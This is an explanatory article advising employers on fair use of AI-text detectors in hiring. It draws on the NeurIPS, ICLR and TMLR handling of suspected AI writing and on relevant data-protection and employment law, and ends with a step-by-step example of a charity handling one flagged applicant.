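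Employers can save a lot of time by shortlisting applicants on merit before rereading flagged applications. If 20% of 1,000 applicants used AI, the detector that catches 66% of AI users and wrongly flags 2% of other applicants would flag 148 people, 16 of whom did not use AI. Rereading all 148 applications for ten minutes each would take about 25 hours. If the employer first shortlists 30 applicants on merit, and flags are unrelated to merit, only four or five of the 30 would be flagged, and rereading their applications would take less than an hour.

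### Rejecting on a score: the NeurIPS precedent

NeurIPS, a large AI conference, has a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. In 2026 the track allowed AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text", and authors had to state how they had used it. The organisers described how they enforced this rule with Pangram 3.3.2 (NeurIPS, 2026).

Pangram divides a paper into windows of text and flags any window that it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI writing. The paper's score is the share of windows flagged. With the usual windows of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of submissions scored 100%. The organisers worried that a short AI passage could get a whole window flagged, so they switched to windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% then fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The smaller windows also made AI-written papers easier to miss.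 The organisers had ChatGPT write ten papers, and all ten scored 100% with the larger windows, but only seven scored at least 90% with the smaller ones.

| Outcome | Score | Other grounds | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 0.9 or more | None | 77 |
| Rejected | 0.8 or more | An author had several solo papers or another rejected paper | 79 |
| Rejected | 0.5 or more | Authors denied using AI or declared nothing | 22 |
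| Asked for evidence | 0.8 to 0.9 | None | 123 |

The organisers issued the 178 rejections, 18.4% of all submissions, before peer review and with no ordinary right of appeal. The other 123 groups of authors had until 15 June to show that they had followed the rule. They had to share a version history that identified the drafts before AI edits, after the heaviest AI edits and as submitted, and show that the AI had added no substance. The organisers said they would consider equivalent evidence.

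One argument for putting the burden of proof on authors is that readers can't tell careful AI use from careless use, so submitting AI text shifts the work of checking it to reviewers. Many recruiters would say the same about job applications.

The organisers also tested for false positives. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference scored 50% or more, which is good evidence that Pangram rarely flags unaided writing, although the true rate could still be nearly 2%. Their test of permitted editing is much weaker. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits to one passage from each of ten papers, but with so few passages, the true rate for any one kind of edit could be as high as 26%. In Karr and colleagues' larger study, an earlier version of Pangram flagged 64% of abstracts that a model had reworded once. The authors most at risk of a wrongful rejection were probably those who had a model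 polish the whole paper and thought this counted as copy-editing.

The rule behind the 22 rejections at a score of 0.5 could be unfair to honest authors. Those who truthfully denied using AI would have lost their place if their paper scored 0.6 by mistake, while authors with the same score who admitted some AI use could have kept theirs. An employer who counts a denial against a flagged applicant risks the same unfairness.

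Hiring also lacks the main safeguard, which is to require that nearly all of a document's windows look AI-written. The organisers could do this because a position paper contains dozens of windows. A 250-word cover letter is a single window of the usual size, so its score can only be 0% or 100%.

Reiter (2026), in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, calls it bad practice to reject a paper as AI-written solely because a detector flagged it, and says people check every such case. ICLR, another AI conference, uses detectors only to choose what to examine, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*.

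### Looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the detector

When software flagged possibly invented references in ICLR's 2026 submissions, at least three people checked each flagged paper. ICLR (2026) reports that the organisers rejected only papers with references they had confirmed were fake, and that authors could appeal. An invented reference is a fault whoever wrote it, so the decision did not depend on whether AI was involved.

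A recruiter can check the letter for faults such as a qualification missing from the CV, conflicting dates, or praise for a product the company doesn't sell. If the recruiter finds none, the flag remains the only evidence of AI use. A colleague can keep the check fair by mixing flagged and unflagged letters without telling the recruiter which are which.

Asking the applicant can reveal more. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the machine-learning journal TMLR, invited authors to talk about ten papers that were heading for rejection. One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one missed the appointment, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026). Shah held interviews about the other seven papers. For three of them, the authors couldn't answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or where the paper supported a claim in its abstract. TMLR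 says that most of the authors struggled with basic or technical questions, and none of the ten papers was accepted.

These papers were already in trouble, and Shah interviewed no comparison group, so the trial doesn't show how often people who wrote good papers would do badly in the interview. TMLR will nonetheless require some authors to be interviewed by an automated system before full review, starting in January 2027, according to its *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026).

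These questions test whether applicants know and can defend what they sent. Someone who gave a chatbot notes on their real experience will usually pass, and should pass if the employer is worried about invented experience. For a job that requires good writing, the supervised task described earlier is more useful, and marking 30 short pieces at ten minutes each takes only five hours.

Measuring scores across the whole pool of applications is the only use of a detector that can't directly harm an individual applicant. The NeurIPS organisers found that the share of position papers scoring 100% rose from 8.2% in 2025 to 28.2% in 2026. An employer who saw a similar rise could stop asking for cover letters, or stop scoring them, without accusing anybody.

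### How applicants react

Some applicants change honest writing to avoid suspicion. In *Neither side thinks hiring is working*, Cawley (2026) reports that Gen Z job seekers are rewriting their CVs because they worry about sounding like AI. McGraw, the ghostwriter in the opening case, leaves out commas for the same reason.

Editing an application to avoid a flag takes time and may make it worse, since the phrases an applicant removes could be the clearest way to describe the job. An applicant who writes a letter without AI and then puts it through a humaniser as a precaution ends up with an AI-rewritten letter and can no longer truthfully deny using AI. Employers can reduce the pressure to do this by saying in the advert which help they allow and that they won't reject anyone on a detector's result alone.

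### What the law requires

The US Federal Trade Commission's case against Workado is a good reason to ask a detector vendor for test results on job applications. Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate, but the commission said independent testing had put its accuracy on general-purpose text at 53%. According to the complaint, the model had been built to classify academic writing. The commission's final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The order concerns advertising and doesn't decide when an employer may act on a flag.

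In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made by software alone that significantly affect a person. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. If a contract or consent exception allows such a decision, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Having a recruiter approve every rejection may not be enough to avoid these rules. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving it relies on it heavily.

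Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows automated decisions in more circumstances but keeps similar safeguards. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. An amendment postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

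US rules on AI in hiring vary by state and city. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions, and it forbids uses that have a discriminatory effect. New York City requires employers to notify candidates and have an independent bias audit done each year if they use tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years.

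None of these measures mentions AI-text detection by name, and neither the Workado order nor the SCHUFA judgment is a ruling on its use in hiring. A detector that decides which applicants advance looks much more like the tools these rules describe than one that only prompts a recruiter to ask a question. State rules in particular change often, so an employer should check the current text before screening applicants.

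### One flagged applicant, step by step

Suppose a national food charity wants a volunteer coordinator who will also write its newsletter, and asks applicants for a 300-word writing sample. The advert says applicants may use a tool to correct spelling and grammar but not to draft or reword. It also says that the charity will run samples through a detector, and that a flag will lead to a conversation and never to automatic rejection. The charity's contract forbids the detector company to keep the samples. The NeurIPS organisers obtained the same condition from Pangram.

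The charity first draws up its shortlist without telling the markers any detector results. The shortlist includes the library volunteer from the earlier examples, whose sample the detector has labelled "AI". A staff member checks that the software received the whole sample and nothing else, that the text meets the minimum length, and that the label isn't "mixed". The charity records the result, the date and the software version.

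Next the charity estimates the chance that the flagged applicant broke the rule. The detector flagged 5 of the charity's 500 old samples (1%) and 70% of its AI-written test samples. If between 10% and 20% of applicants broke the rule, the chance is between 89% and 95%. But 5 flags in 500 is also consistent with a false-positive rate of 2.3%, which would lower the 89% to 77%. The chance that the applicant is innocent is therefore between one in 20 and one in four, which is far too high to justify a rejection.

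The charity then writes to tell the applicant that a detector flagged the sample, that detectors make mistakes, and that the applicant is still on the shortlist. It repeats the rule and asks how the applicant wrote the piece. The applicant is welcome to send notes or earlier drafts, but the charity makes clear that having none won't count against them, since many people write a short text in one sitting and save only the final version.

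At the interview, the charity asks every candidate about their sample. It asks this candidate how the list of nearby volunteers worked and what happened on the Saturday when the children's desk closed. All candidates also spend 40 minutes writing a newsletter item under supervision, with adjustments for disabled candidates who need them.

If the applicant admits that a chatbot reworded the sample, the charity can apply whatever penalty it set in advance for everyone who admits this. If the applicant denies it and nothing else contradicts the denial, the charity disregards the flag and judges the applicant's writing on the supervised piece, as it does for the other candidates. The charity can reject the applicant for a weak supervised piece because the job involves writing, but it doesn't treat that piece as proof that the sample was AI-written.

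Whoever makes the decision writes down reasons that don't depend on the detector's result, or names the breach that the applicant admitted. A rejected applicant can see the result and those reasons, and has ten working days to appeal to a manager who took no part in the decision. The charity doesn't fill the post until that period ends. It also counts the flags that applicants later show to be wrong. If these become more common than it expected from its old samples, it stops using the detector until it has retested it.
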